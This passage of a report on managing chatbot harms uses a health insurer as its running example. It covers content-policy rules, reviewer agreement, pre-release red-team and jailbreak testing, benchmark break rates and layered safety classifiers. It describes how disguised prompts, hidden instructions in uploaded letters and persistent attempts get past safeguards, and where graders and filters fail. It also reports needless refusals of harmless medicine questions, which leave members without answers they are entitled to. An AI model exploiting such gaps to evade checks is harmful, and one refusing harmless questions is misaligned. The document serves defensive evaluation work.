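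Practitioners' votes and the incident record differed most on misinformation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. The combined score moved it from ninth to seventh. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on raw incidents it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

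OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because companies fight it hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice attacks, companies fixed them privately, or attacks were rare.

Invicti takes the high count for misinformation as a sign that many teams underestimate the risk, and thinks that seventh place is "probably still conservative". The count shows that false output causes enough recorded trouble to deserve a place on a security team's list. It doesn't show how often chatbots give false answers, because nobody knows how many conversations the incidents came from. It also doesn't measure damage, since a wrong opening time and a wrong dose can each be one incident.

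The ranking also depends on where the data came from. Vulnerability databases mostly exclude false statements by a model, so most of the misinformation cases presumably came from the database of AI harms. If the project had included more records from that database, misinformation would probably have ranked even higher. Voters may also have considered whose job each risk is. A security engineer who thinks that false answers are common, but that another team should deal with them, might reasonably rank them low on a list of security risks.

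The order of OWASP's ten entries is therefore a weak guide to the insurer's priorities. Because its chatbot answers medical and financial questions all day, the insurer would probably put false answers near the top of its list wherever OWASP had placed them.

### Writing a rule that reviewers apply alike

A row such as "dangerous medicine advice" tells a reviewer very little about a particular reply. The content policy has to turn it into a rule that two people, reading separately, would apply in the same way. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model that labels content according to a written policy, uses a standard format for such rules. Each has a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. A rule on combining medicines for a general-purpose chatbot might look like this:

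| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | A reply breaks the rule if it tells someone they can take two medicines together when the company's drug reference lists a serious interaction between them. |
| Breaks the rule | "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." "Ibuprofen should be fine with warfarin, but check with your doctor." |
| Allowed | "Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding if you take warfarin. Ask a pharmacist what else you could use." |
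| Exception for medicine | A reply may explain that doctors sometimes prescribe a risky combination under supervision, if it also states the danger. |
| Exception for news | A reply may report that somebody made the false claim, if it makes clear that the claim is false. |
| Exception for fiction | A character in a story may give the bad advice. If the user then asks whether it is true, the rule applies to the answer. |
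| Refer to a senior reviewer | The drug reference doesn't cover one of the products. |

The definition refers to a drug reference so that reviewers don't need to know pharmacology. The second violating example shows that a disclaimer doesn't excuse a false answer, because reviewers would otherwise disagree about this. The exceptions depend on what the reply does, not on who the user claims to be, because a reviewer can't check whether someone is a doctor. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests how models apply moderation rules to images and text. Its reviewers similarly flag a case for a senior decision if judging it would require unsupported assumptions about a person's identity or intent.

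Ghosh and colleagues make comparable exceptions in the MLCommons guidance. A chatbot shouldn't encourage anyone to rob a bank, but a robber in a story may encourage an accomplice. Hateful views may appear in educational material. Reviewers should judge the reply rather than the request, though the request can help them understand what the user intended. General information is usually acceptable, but a reply must not enable crime or self-harm by supplying obscure knowledge or turning public facts into a plan of action.

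The team can test whether a rule works by having several people label the same replies independently. The share of replies on which they agree is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 replies. If both flag the same 18 and each flags two more that the other passes, they agree on 96 replies, including 18 of the 22 that either of them flagged. If both flag the same two replies and each again flags two more alone, they still agree on 96, but on only two of the six that either of them flagged.

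The F1 score brings out the difference. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one reviewer's labels treated as the correct answers. It comes out the same whichever reviewer is chosen:

F1 = 2 × (flagged by both) / (total flags by the first reviewer + total flags by the second)

It is 0.9 (36/40) in the first case and 0.5 (4/8) in the second. *CoPE* requires human raters to reach at least 0.9 on a policy before its training method can use that policy. Cohen's kappa falls from 0.88 to 0.48 between the two cases.

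When the score is low, the team needs to know why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for disagreement about safety labels. The first is operational failure, where someone doesn't follow the instructions, for example by judging the request instead of the reply. More training may help with that. The second is an ambiguous policy, which its author has to rewrite. The third is that people understand the rule but hold different values, for instance about sexual information. In that case, a manager with the authority to choose has to set the company's rule.

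*RuleSafe-VL* also shows how to run a practice round before the real labelling. Reviewers label a pilot set separately, review their disagreements with an adjudicator and refine the boundaries of each label. The published agreement figures exclude the pilot cases because including them would inflate the figures.

Not everyone accepts agreement as the goal. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes safety classifiers for Polish, reports no agreement scores because such scores assume that each text has one correct label. Its classifiers are trained on the percentage of people who put a text in a category, so a text that half of them flagged is treated as uncertain. This sensibly keeps information that a majority vote throws away. But a product must either show a reply or block it, and even *Bielik Guard* uses a cut-off of 60 per cent when it needs a yes or no. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026)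 adds that a policy can define harmful content clearly and still leave a wide range of cases where nobody can tell whether something is harmful enough to remove. For the insurer, a low agreement score is a reason to look at the disputed replies, though some will remain disputed however many times it rewrites the policy.

### What the public policies leave out

Companies' published rules are much less specific. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, presented at USENIX Security, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected 51 web pages in late 2024 and found moderation rules scattered across 44 of them. Only CivitAI put all its rules on forbidden content in a separate policy or section.

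The policies covered prohibited uses thoroughly but gave users much less information about what they could do when something went wrong. All 14 tools banned attempts to bypass their restrictions, 13 had explicit rules on output, and 12 also had rules on what people later did with the output. Only five explained how to report problematic output other than copyright violations, and only five clearly described how to appeal without going to court. Most of those appeals covered account restrictions, so a user whose harmless request was blocked usually had no way to challenge the block.

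To see how users experienced moderation, Gao and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about creative work with six of the tools. They analysed a random sample of 130 of the 1,123 relevant posts, with 3,839 comments. The sample included examples of successful blocking for all six tools, such as refused requests for pornography or scams. But users of all six also complained that moderation ignored context, for example by treating violence in a fantasy story as a threat. Complaints about harmless requests being blocked, inconsistent decisions and unclear explanations each appeared for five tools. One user found that an image generator blocked the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait, and another waited five months to recover an account.

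These posts can't show how often moderation fails, because people are more likely to post about a frustrating refusal than about using a tool without one. The study also covers only creative tasks, and the tools have changed since 2024. The study is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur, several of which match the gaps in the policies. People who asked a chatbot why it had blocked them sometimes got an invented reason, because the model had no access to the real one. The insurer could avoid this by having the software display the name of the rule that a request triggered and a link to appeal.

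### Who owns each risk

The team that can change the main control for a harm should own that row. Security can restrict which records and tools the chatbot reaches, so it should own data leaks and most prompt injection. Trust and safety writes the content policy, reviews disputed replies and acts against abusive accounts. The model team chooses the model, its instructions and the documents it answers from, so it should own false answers. Lawyers advise on which duties apply and negotiate the contract with the developer, but they can't adjust a filter when a problem arises, so they seldom make good owners of a risk in daily use. A health insurer also needs a clinician to approve the medical rules.

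OWASP favours controls outside the model. Invicti quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that permissions can be exact even though a model's behaviour is not. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects that companies will respond by adding too many approval steps, and that an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own faults. His objection has some force for software agents that maintain code, but less for an insurance chatbot, which needs to read only the records of the member who signed in.

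Permissions do little to prevent false answers, however. A chatbot with no access to anything can still tell a patient to take the wrong pill. To control what a chatbot says, the deployer depends heavily on the model and any filters around it. The deployer and the developer share responsibility for these, and the split depends on whether the deployer sends requests to a model on the developer's servers or downloads and runs an open-weight model, one whose numerical weights anyone can obtain.

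| Task | Developer hosts the model | Deployer runs open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Developer, plus the deployer if it trains the model further |
| Filtering requests and replies | Often the developer, with the deployer's own rules on top | Deployer |
| Finding abusive users | Mainly the deployer, which can identify individual users | Deployer |
| Taking users' complaints | Deployer, which passes model faults to the developer | Deployer |
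| Replacing a faulty model | Developer | Deployer, once it learns of the fault |

An organization that deploys an open-weight model can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes, but it has to supply most of the safeguards itself. Ghosh and colleagues advise anyone who uses an open model to follow the provider's instructions and run the whole system, which often includes safety filters. They also note that developers who host their models can add safeguards, which a benchmark then tests along with the model. A good grade for a hosted product therefore doesn't apply to the same company's weights running without filters.

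With a hosted model, each company may assume the other has dealt with a problem. NIST includes this risk under "Value Chain and Component Integration", which covers poor vetting of suppliers and anything that makes accountability harder to trace. The insurer's contract should state who filters what, how much notice the developer gives before changing the model, and whom to call about a dangerous reply. The terms of service won't settle these questions. Gao and colleagues found that the terms for 12 of the 14 tools held users ultimately responsible for the input, the output and its later use, but a patient who receives bad advice has no control over how the model works.

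### One team or several

Merging the security and trust-and-safety teams could remove some of this division. The airline scam is a good argument for doing so, because the brands' security teams declined to handle it, and a merged team would have had no other department to refer it to. A merged team could also treat the telephone fraud and the planted pages as one problem, where separate teams might each work on half of it.

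Microsoft's experience supports merging at least the safety and security testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red teaming, in which people attack a product to find its faults, as a way to identify both kinds of risk. Microsoft's testers published the threat model ontology, a common set of terms for describing threats, that they had used on more than 100 products. They recommend testing for harms that are likely to occur in the real world. If the insurer merged its testing, the person who hides an instruction in a hospital letter would also check what the chatbot then tells the patient.

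But finding faults is only part of the work, and Microsoft's lessons include no comparison of merged and separate teams. After the test, a security engineer may spend the week closing an access route while a reviewer decides whether two hundred replies broke the medicines rule, and these jobs need different training. Some material also needs restricted handling. Microsoft's security staff, for example, can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material. A large security team might also put off content problems whenever a conventional breach occurred.

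Separate teams with a shared intake keep most of the advantages of both separate and combined teams. Every report, whether from a researcher or a member, enters one queue. The duty officer assigns it to a single owner, who may ask other teams for help but can't close the report by saying it belongs to another team. This works only if the duty officer has the authority to settle disputes over ownership. A small deployer may not have the choice, because the same few people will handle all the work.

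### Six rows for a health insurer

The table shows part of the insurer's list. The figures are invented. They are estimates of what would happen without the controls, for a chatbot that handles 200,000 conversations a month.

| Harm | Route | Likelihood | Damage | Main control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous medicine advice | Ordinary question | 4 a month | Serious injury | Answer from the drug reference or refer to a pharmacist | Model team |
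| 2. Wrong answer about cover | Ordinary question | 300 a month | Unpaid bills, delayed treatment | Quote the plan's wording; staff confirm expensive cases | Model team |
| 3. Leak of members' records | Hidden instruction in an uploaded letter | Once in five years | Exposure of every member's health data | Limit each session to the signed-in member's records | Security |
| 4. Invented symptoms for a false claim | Misuse by a member | 20 a month | Fraud losses | Refuse; refer suspicious claims to investigators | Trust and safety |
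| 5. Encouragement of self-harm | Message from a member in crisis | Once a year | Death | Detect signs of crisis and bring in trained staff | Trust and safety |
| 6. Referral to a fraudulent phone line | Planted web page | 5 a year | Stolen money and identity data | Take numbers only from the insurer's own directory | Security |

The estimates for the first two rows are based on guessed rates. If 2 per cent of conversations concern medicines and one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, the chatbot gives four such answers a month. If 30 per cent concern cover and one answer in 200 is wrong, it gives 300 wrong answers a month. The insurer can replace these guesses once it has tested the product and sampled real conversations.

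Many companies rank harms by scoring likelihood and damage from one to five and multiplying the two. Wrong answers about cover might get five for likelihood and two for damage, for a score of ten. Encouragement of self-harm might get one and five, for a score of five, and so rank lower. Few people would accept that order, and the insurer could avoid it by requiring a working control before launch for anything that could kill someone, whatever its score.

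The control for leaked records mainly reduces the damage. The model may still follow a hidden instruction, but the session can reach only one member's file. Leaking one person's psychiatric history is still serious, though far less harmful than leaking everyone's, so Hayes's description of such a limit as turning "a breach into a log entry" is too optimistic for a health insurer.

For false claims, a refusal may achieve little, because a dishonest member can write the symptoms without help or use another chatbot. The investigators who check claims are the stronger control, and they need to know that a fluent medical history is no longer a sign of an honest one. The fraudulent phone line is much easier to deal with, because the insurer already knows its own telephone numbers and can stop the chatbot from taking them from the web before the scores are settled.

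## Testing for harmful output before release

The insurer's list is based on guesses, such as that one in every thousand answers about medicines will be dangerously wrong. Testing before launch can replace some of those guesses with measurements and show whether the planned controls work. But a claim that a chatbot is "95 per cent safe" can refer to three different tests, and a good result on one does not predict the results of the others.

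In an ordinary-question test, testers ask what members are likely to ask, such as whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin. In an open-request test, they ask for something harmful without disguising it. In an attack test, they try to defeat the safeguards with jailbreaks or by uploading a hospital letter that contains a hidden instruction. A chatbot that refuses every request to invent symptoms may still give wrong drug advice, because it wouldn't refuse a patient's question about warfarin.

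| Test | Example | Route to harm | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | Accident in ordinary use | Average rate of harmful replies |
| Open requests | "Invent symptoms for my claim" | Misuse without a jailbreak | Average rate for each type of harm |
| Attacks | The same request in disguise, or an instruction hidden in a letter | Misuse with a jailbreak, or an attack by a third party | Success rate of the best attack, and the effort it took |

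The open-request test comes from trust and safety, since a content policy already lists what testers should ask for. The attack test comes from security, where a company pays testers to break into its systems. One break-in is usually enough in a security test, but a model's replies vary, so people testing a model also have to count how often an attack works.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the insurer tests its rule on combining medicines. The testers write 150 questions about pairs of medicines for which the drug reference lists a serious interaction, and 50 about pairs with no known interaction. They copy the brand names, misspellings and worried phrasing of past calls to the helpline so that the questions resemble those members ask.

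The testers send each question five times, in separate conversations. If a question gets a dangerous answer one time in five, a tester who asks it once has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem. Asking it five times cuts that chance to 33 per cent. This produces 750 replies to the risky questions and 250 to the harmless ones.

A pharmacist could read all 1,000 replies, but the insurer will want to repeat the test whenever it changes the product. It therefore has another language model, the grader, label the replies according to the written rule. Human reviewers check the grader by reading every reply it flagged and a random third of those it passed, because a small random sample of all the replies would contain very few violations.

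| Grader's label | Replies to risky questions | Replies people read | Violations they found | Estimated violations in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Passed | 720 | 240 | 2 | 6 |

The best estimate is 24 violations in 750 replies, or 3.2 per cent. The grader's recall is 75 per cent (18 of 24) and its precision is 60 per cent (18 of 30). Its count of 30 is fairly close to 24 only because its 12 false alarms partly cancel its six misses. The estimate of six misses is also uncertain because it depends on two replies. The true number could plausibly be anything from two to about 18, and the insurer can narrow that range only by paying people to read more of the passed replies.

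Published checks of automated graders vary in strictness. Microsoft sells a testing tool in which one model writes hostile prompts and another grades the replies. To check the grader, Microsoft compared its ratings with those of human reviewers on 500 English texts for each type of harm, using a severity scale from 0 to 7. The grader and reviewers agreed well on self-harm and sexual content but less well on violence and hate, partly because they had used different versions of the guidelines. Microsoft's loosest measure counted ratings up to two levels apart as a match. Two graders choosing ratings at random would match 53 per cent of the time by that measure, and a two-level difference can decide whether a reply counts as a violation.

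The reviewers also read the 250 replies to harmless questions and find that 20 are needless refusals, an over-refusal rate of 8 per cent. The insurer should report this figure next to the 3.2 per cent, because a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would have no violations, but members would stop using it.

Neither figure predicts what will happen after launch, because the testers chose the questions. If one in 30 of members' medicine questions concerns a risky pair, a 3.2 per cent failure rate on those pairs means about one dangerous answer per thousand medicine questions, which was the insurer's original guess. The insurer can check the one-in-30 assumption only against real traffic.

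### What a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer improves the chatbot, repeats the test and finds no violations in 1,000 replies. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the number of clean replies gives roughly the same limit. For a service that gives ten million replies a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would produce 30,000 harmful replies a day.

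A chatbot that gave one dangerous answer in a thousand would pass a 1,000-reply test with no violations 37 per cent of the time. The insurer needs about 3,000 replies without a violation to be confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. If the chatbot always gets certain questions wrong and always gets the rest right, five replies to the same question provide no more evidence than one. The insurer's 1,000 replies would then count as 200, and the upper limit would be 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3. Repeating a question helps to catch an intermittent fault, but asking more distinct questions is a better way to show that the overall failure rate is low.

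Small rates matter even more when someone keeps trying. If a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts to break it, a blackmailer who spends an afternoon making 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts, however, are not independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, anyone who made 125 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average contestant made more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people succeeded at all, about 133 times each on average. Some of the others probably gave up early, but people also differ in skill, and someone who finds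 a method that works can use it again. The 63 per cent figure is therefore too low for a skilled attacker and too high for an unskilled one.

### Average rates and worst cases

When patients ask an insurer's chatbot about their pills, the number who come to harm depends on how many ask and how often the answer is dangerous. Because patients aren't trying to make the chatbot fail, the right measure is the average rate of dangerous answers over typical questions. The insurer might still calculate this rate separately for groups such as members who write in Spanish, since a good overall average can hide poor results for a small group.

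An average success rate across attacks can understate the danger, because attackers look for the method that works. Suppose testers try ten kinds of attack, of which nine never work and one works 80 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 8 per cent, but an attacker who knows the effective method will succeed four times out of five. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in the draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, which gives every tactic equal weight. Two tactics greatly reduced the models' scores and one had almost no effect, so including the weak tactics made the overall result look better. Goel and colleagues state that the grade is not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

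The worst output that testers find depends on how hard they look. A model that a few staff attacked for a day may look stronger than one that thousands of contestants attacked for two weeks, so a fair comparison gives each model the same attacks and budget. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared four models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

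For open requests, testers can reasonably average results within one type of harm, because the people who make these requests don't adapt their wording. Averaging across types is less useful, because a model could refuse thousands of requests for insults, comply with a handful for weapons instructions, and still get an excellent overall score.

### Current results

For years, companies' safety results were hard to compare because each company chose its own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. Several organisations now run the same tests on many models.

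For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 hazardous prompts to 39 systems, all built on open-weight models. They then sent disguised versions of the same prompts and compared the share of safe replies to the two sets.

| Hazard | Safe replies to plain prompts | Safe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% |
| Specialised advice | 84.9% | 64.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% |
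| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% |
| All twelve hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% |

The figures for specialised advice are of little use to the insurer, because the benchmark doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice. A smaller trial combined text with pictures. The question "Should I drink this?" and a photograph of a bleach bottle are each harmless alone, but together they call for a warning. Across five systems, safe replies fell from 83 per cent to 58 per cent under attack.

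MLCommons converts the scores into grades, and 35 of the 39 text systems got a lower grade under attack. None got better than Good. A buyer could easily misread that word, because grades are relative to a reference system. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system can earn a Good with as many as 23.1 per cent of its replies marked as violations. The limit for an Excellent is 0.1 per cent.

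The grader's errors make the percentages less reliable than they look. Goel and colleagues tried five candidate graders on 921 items with known answers, rewritten with the attack tactics. The one they chose missed 17.1 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of harmless replies. Another wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent but missed 84.8 per cent of violations. They preferred false alarms to misses, which is sensible for a safety test but inflates the violation count. With *t* as the true share of violations, the chosen grader would flag:

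0.829 × *t* + 0.297 × (1 − *t*)

It flagged about 40 per cent of replies under attack. If its error rates were the same for those replies as for the 921 items, about 19 per cent of all replies under attack were actually violations.

The formula can't be right for the plain prompts. The grader flagged 20 per cent of those replies, but a false positive rate of 29.7 per cent would have produced more flags than that by mistake alone. The grader's false positive rate must therefore have been lower on plain prompts than on disguised ones, and grader error may explain some of the fall from 79.9 to 60.1 per cent. Some of the fall is probably real, because systems responded very differently to the same tactic, and a grader that made the same errors on all of them wouldn't produce that pattern. Goel and colleagues call the accuracy too low for a finished benchmark, and MLCommons warns against using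 the results for high-stakes decisions. In later work on methods, MLCommons recommends checking a grader separately on each family of attacks, because a grader can have good average accuracy and still consistently misjudge one kind of attack.

Gray Swan has newer results that include closed models. One of its benchmarks measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards, and another does the same for biological weapons. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed on 1.4 per cent of chemical and 2.9 per cent of biological attempts, while those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In the contest that month, the hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent of attempts, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent. A 0.3 per cent rate is very good by current standards, but it still gives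 an attacker a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

None of these rates measures how often a model refuses legitimate requests. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that scores models on both the share of harmful requests they refuse and the share of harmless ones they answer. The company, which compares AI models, combined four public tests with its own test of common attacks. The harmful and harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model can't reach the top by refusing everything. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including help with weapons and hacking. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

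One of the public tests behind the index is based on FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company further trained an NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, to improve its results on this test. The first stage of training cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 15.3, but the over-refusal rate had risen from its original 8.0 per cent to 12.5 per cent, or about 22 more refusals among the 500 harmless prompts. Scale AI wrote both the benchmark and much of the training data, which may have helped the model on this test in particular.

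Over-refusal would be much rarer in ordinary use, because few people write requests that resemble a request for a weapon. Whether the lower risk is worth the extra refusals depends on the product. An analyst who summarises reports of chemical accidents would notice refusals every day, while a health insurer's members might never see one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no framework for weighing these trade-offs.

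### How good scores can mislead

Public tests tend to get easier to pass because developers can train on the questions, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that quote them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a well-known over-refusal test with 450 prompts and marks it as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate good models from better ones. Models may have reached those scores by improving or by learning the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, though outsiders then can't check their quality.

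MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts for each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official safety test. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the private ones has probably been trained on them. The draft jailbreak benchmark took its prompts from the practice set. If a developer had trained a model on those prompts, its score without jailbreaks would be inflated, and the drop in score with jailbreaks would be exaggerated.

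The MLCommons tests also stop after one prompt and one reply. A member in crisis may mention suicide only after half an hour of questions about sleeping pills, and an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase and try again. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that single-turn benchmarks systematically understate the risk from people who persist. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding that risk, but MLCommons lists the same limitation. Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks include multi-turn attacks.

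Testing is also mostly in English. The jailbreak benchmark uses only English, and Microsoft recommends its tool mainly for English text. However, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 other languages. The insurer should have native speakers write some of its Spanish questions, because a translation of the English set would miss the slang and local medicine names that members use.

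Even a well-designed test may run a model in a different configuration from the released product. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety filters and closed models through their makers' own services, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each. A low score for an open model therefore doesn't show how it would behave behind a deployer's filters. Reasoning settings can also change the results. After Scale AI's training, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a risk score of 15.3 when it reasoned before answering and 38.1 when it didn't. Before the training, it had scored 25.8 with reasoning on, so a deployer who switched reasoning off for faster replies would raise the risk score by more than the training had lowered it.

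Models also change quickly. *A Safety Report* found that GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to 91.59 per cent of standard test prompts at the start of 2026, but by November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2. The surest approach is to test the insurer's own chatbot, with its instructions, drug reference and filters in place, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. Microsoft's tool works this way, sending its prompts to the deployer's application. Some harms will still go untested, partly because the law limits how anyone can test for child sexual abuse material.

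### Whether red-teaming assures anyone

A common criticism of red-teaming is that it reassures the public without establishing that a model is safe. The developer usually decides who attacks the model, which version they get, how long they have, and what they may publish. If testers find little, the launch announcement can present this as evidence of safety, although they may just have had too little time. Nothing obliges the developer to delay the release even if they find many problems. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues complained that outsiders couldn't corroborate evaluators' pre-release tests, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

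Defenders of red-teaming reply that it was never meant to prove a model safe. A successful attack is solid evidence of a fault, and a developer who learns of it before launch can act on it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its own ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Security teams have long accepted penetration tests as useful, even though passing one does not prove that a system is secure.

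The defenders' comparison with penetration tests holds only up to a point, because a developer can't patch a model against every variation of an attack. The criticism is also about how companies use the results, since a marketing department can call the model "rigorously tested" even when the technical report makes only a modest claim.

Companies can address much of the criticism by publishing how hard the testers tried and by letting the results affect the release. Gray Swan publishes the number of contestants and attempts alongside its break rates, so readers can judge how much weight to give a low rate. Cisco recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks with every release and hold back a deployment if the worst results have deteriorated.

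The insurer can do the same on a smaller scale by setting its pass marks before anyone sees a result. It might require no dangerous answers to 3,000 different questions about risky pairs of medicines, an over-refusal rate below 10 per cent, and no cases where an uploaded letter makes the chatbot bring up another member's records. If the chatbot fails, the insurer delays the launch, and only the clinician who approved the medical rules can agree to lower the pass mark for medicines.

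## Filtering requests and responses in live use

A chatbot that passes its tests will still get requests that its testers never thought of. Deployers therefore check live conversations too, usually with safety classifiers on both the requests and the responses. Security teams contributed the idea of layering imperfect defences so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Trust-and-safety teams contributed automated scanning, but they could often scan and remove a post after it appeared. A chatbot's user reads the reply immediately, so filtering has to be very fast.

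### One message through the layers

Suppose a member asks the health insurer's chatbot to invent three months of back pain for a claim. The software first sends the request to a classifier, which scores it against the content policy. An undisguised request like this should get a high score, and the software can then block it before it reaches the main model. The classifier also needs to read whatever the member uploads, because a hospital letter may contain a hidden instruction even when the typed message is harmless.

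A request that passes the filter goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse some things. The model has more options than a classifier, which only produces a score. For example, it might decline to invent symptoms but explain how to describe real ones to a doctor. This partial answer adds almost no computation, because the model has to write some reply anyway. But the model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another, and a jailbreak can get past its refusals.

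Another classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. It can catch harmful text even if the request looked innocent or a jailbreak worked on the model. It works better if it also receives the request, because "Yes, that should be fine" is harmless unless the member asked about something dangerous, such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Even with the request, a general safety classifier might pass that reply, because it checks for forbidden kinds of content and may not detect drug interactions. The insurer therefore needs a separate check against its drug reference.

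Checking the reply can cause a noticeable delay. If the model takes six seconds to write a 300-word reply and the software holds it until the classifier has checked all of it, the member waits at least six seconds to see anything. Displaying the words as they arrive lets the member start reading at once, but they may have read half of a harmful reply before the classifier stops it.

When a filter blocks a request or response, the user gets a fallback, which can be a fixed refusal, a transfer to a member of staff or an answer from a less capable model. A good fallback makes false alarms much less harmful. If the insurer's filter mistakes "this back pain is killing me" for a suicidal message, an offer to talk to a nurse does little damage, but a bare refusal would leave someone in pain without help.

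| Layer | What it adds | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | Stops open misuse before the model runs; can spot hidden instructions in uploads | Harmful requests that look ordinary | A classifier run on every message |
| Trained refusal | Can give a partial answer that suits the conversation | Jailbreaks | Training; some needless refusals |
| Check on the reply | Catches harmful text whatever the request looked like | False statements that look like normal advice | Delay, and computing for every reply |
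| Fallback | Gives a wrongly blocked user something useful | Anything the filters passed | A second model or staff time |

### How classifiers are built

Many commercial classifiers have fixed categories, such as violence or self-harm, and return a severity level or a probability for each. The deployer chooses the score at which its software blocks a message. These classifiers are quick to set up, but the supplier chooses the categories, and few suppliers would include one for invented insurance claims.

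Another kind of classifier applies a written policy supplied with each message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, works this way. The insurer could give it the rule on combining medicines and quickly change the wording without retraining the model. However, processing the policy and reasoning about how it applies to every message takes more time and computing power than running a small classifier with fixed categories.

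A developer can also train a classifier on artificial examples based on a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes this method. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules on what is harmful and what is allowed, and uses it to generate large amounts of training data. It adds variations of these examples, and it includes large pools of harmless requests and replies to reduce false alarms. To change the policy, the developer generates new data and retrains the classifier, which is slower than editing a prompt, but no one has to collect thousands of real requests for weapons instructions.

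Companies also combine these kinds of classifier. OpenAI has used a fast model to identify conversations about biology and a more compute-intensive one to examine them.

### Why most flagged messages can be harmless

Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, break its content policy. A filter with 95 per cent recall catches 9,500 and misses 500. If it has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless messages. Its precision is therefore:

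9,500 / (9,500 + 99,900) = 8.7 per cent

More than nine in ten of the people whose messages the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. If its designers cut the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent with the same recall, it would wrongly flag 9,990 messages and precision would rise to about 49 per cent. They would need a better classifier or another check to achieve this, because just raising the score required to block a message would also let more violations through.

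A second classifier can check every message the original filter flags, and the software can block only the messages that both flag. If the second classifier also has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, it flags 9,025 of the 9,500 violations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Precision rises to 90 per cent, but the system misses 975 violations instead of 500.

This calculation assumes that the classifiers make mistakes independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless message when the first has flagged it. That is unlikely if both were trained on similar examples. Both may flag a nurse's question about overdoses, for instance, for the same reason. If the second classifier confirms 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, the system blocks 29,970 harmless messages.

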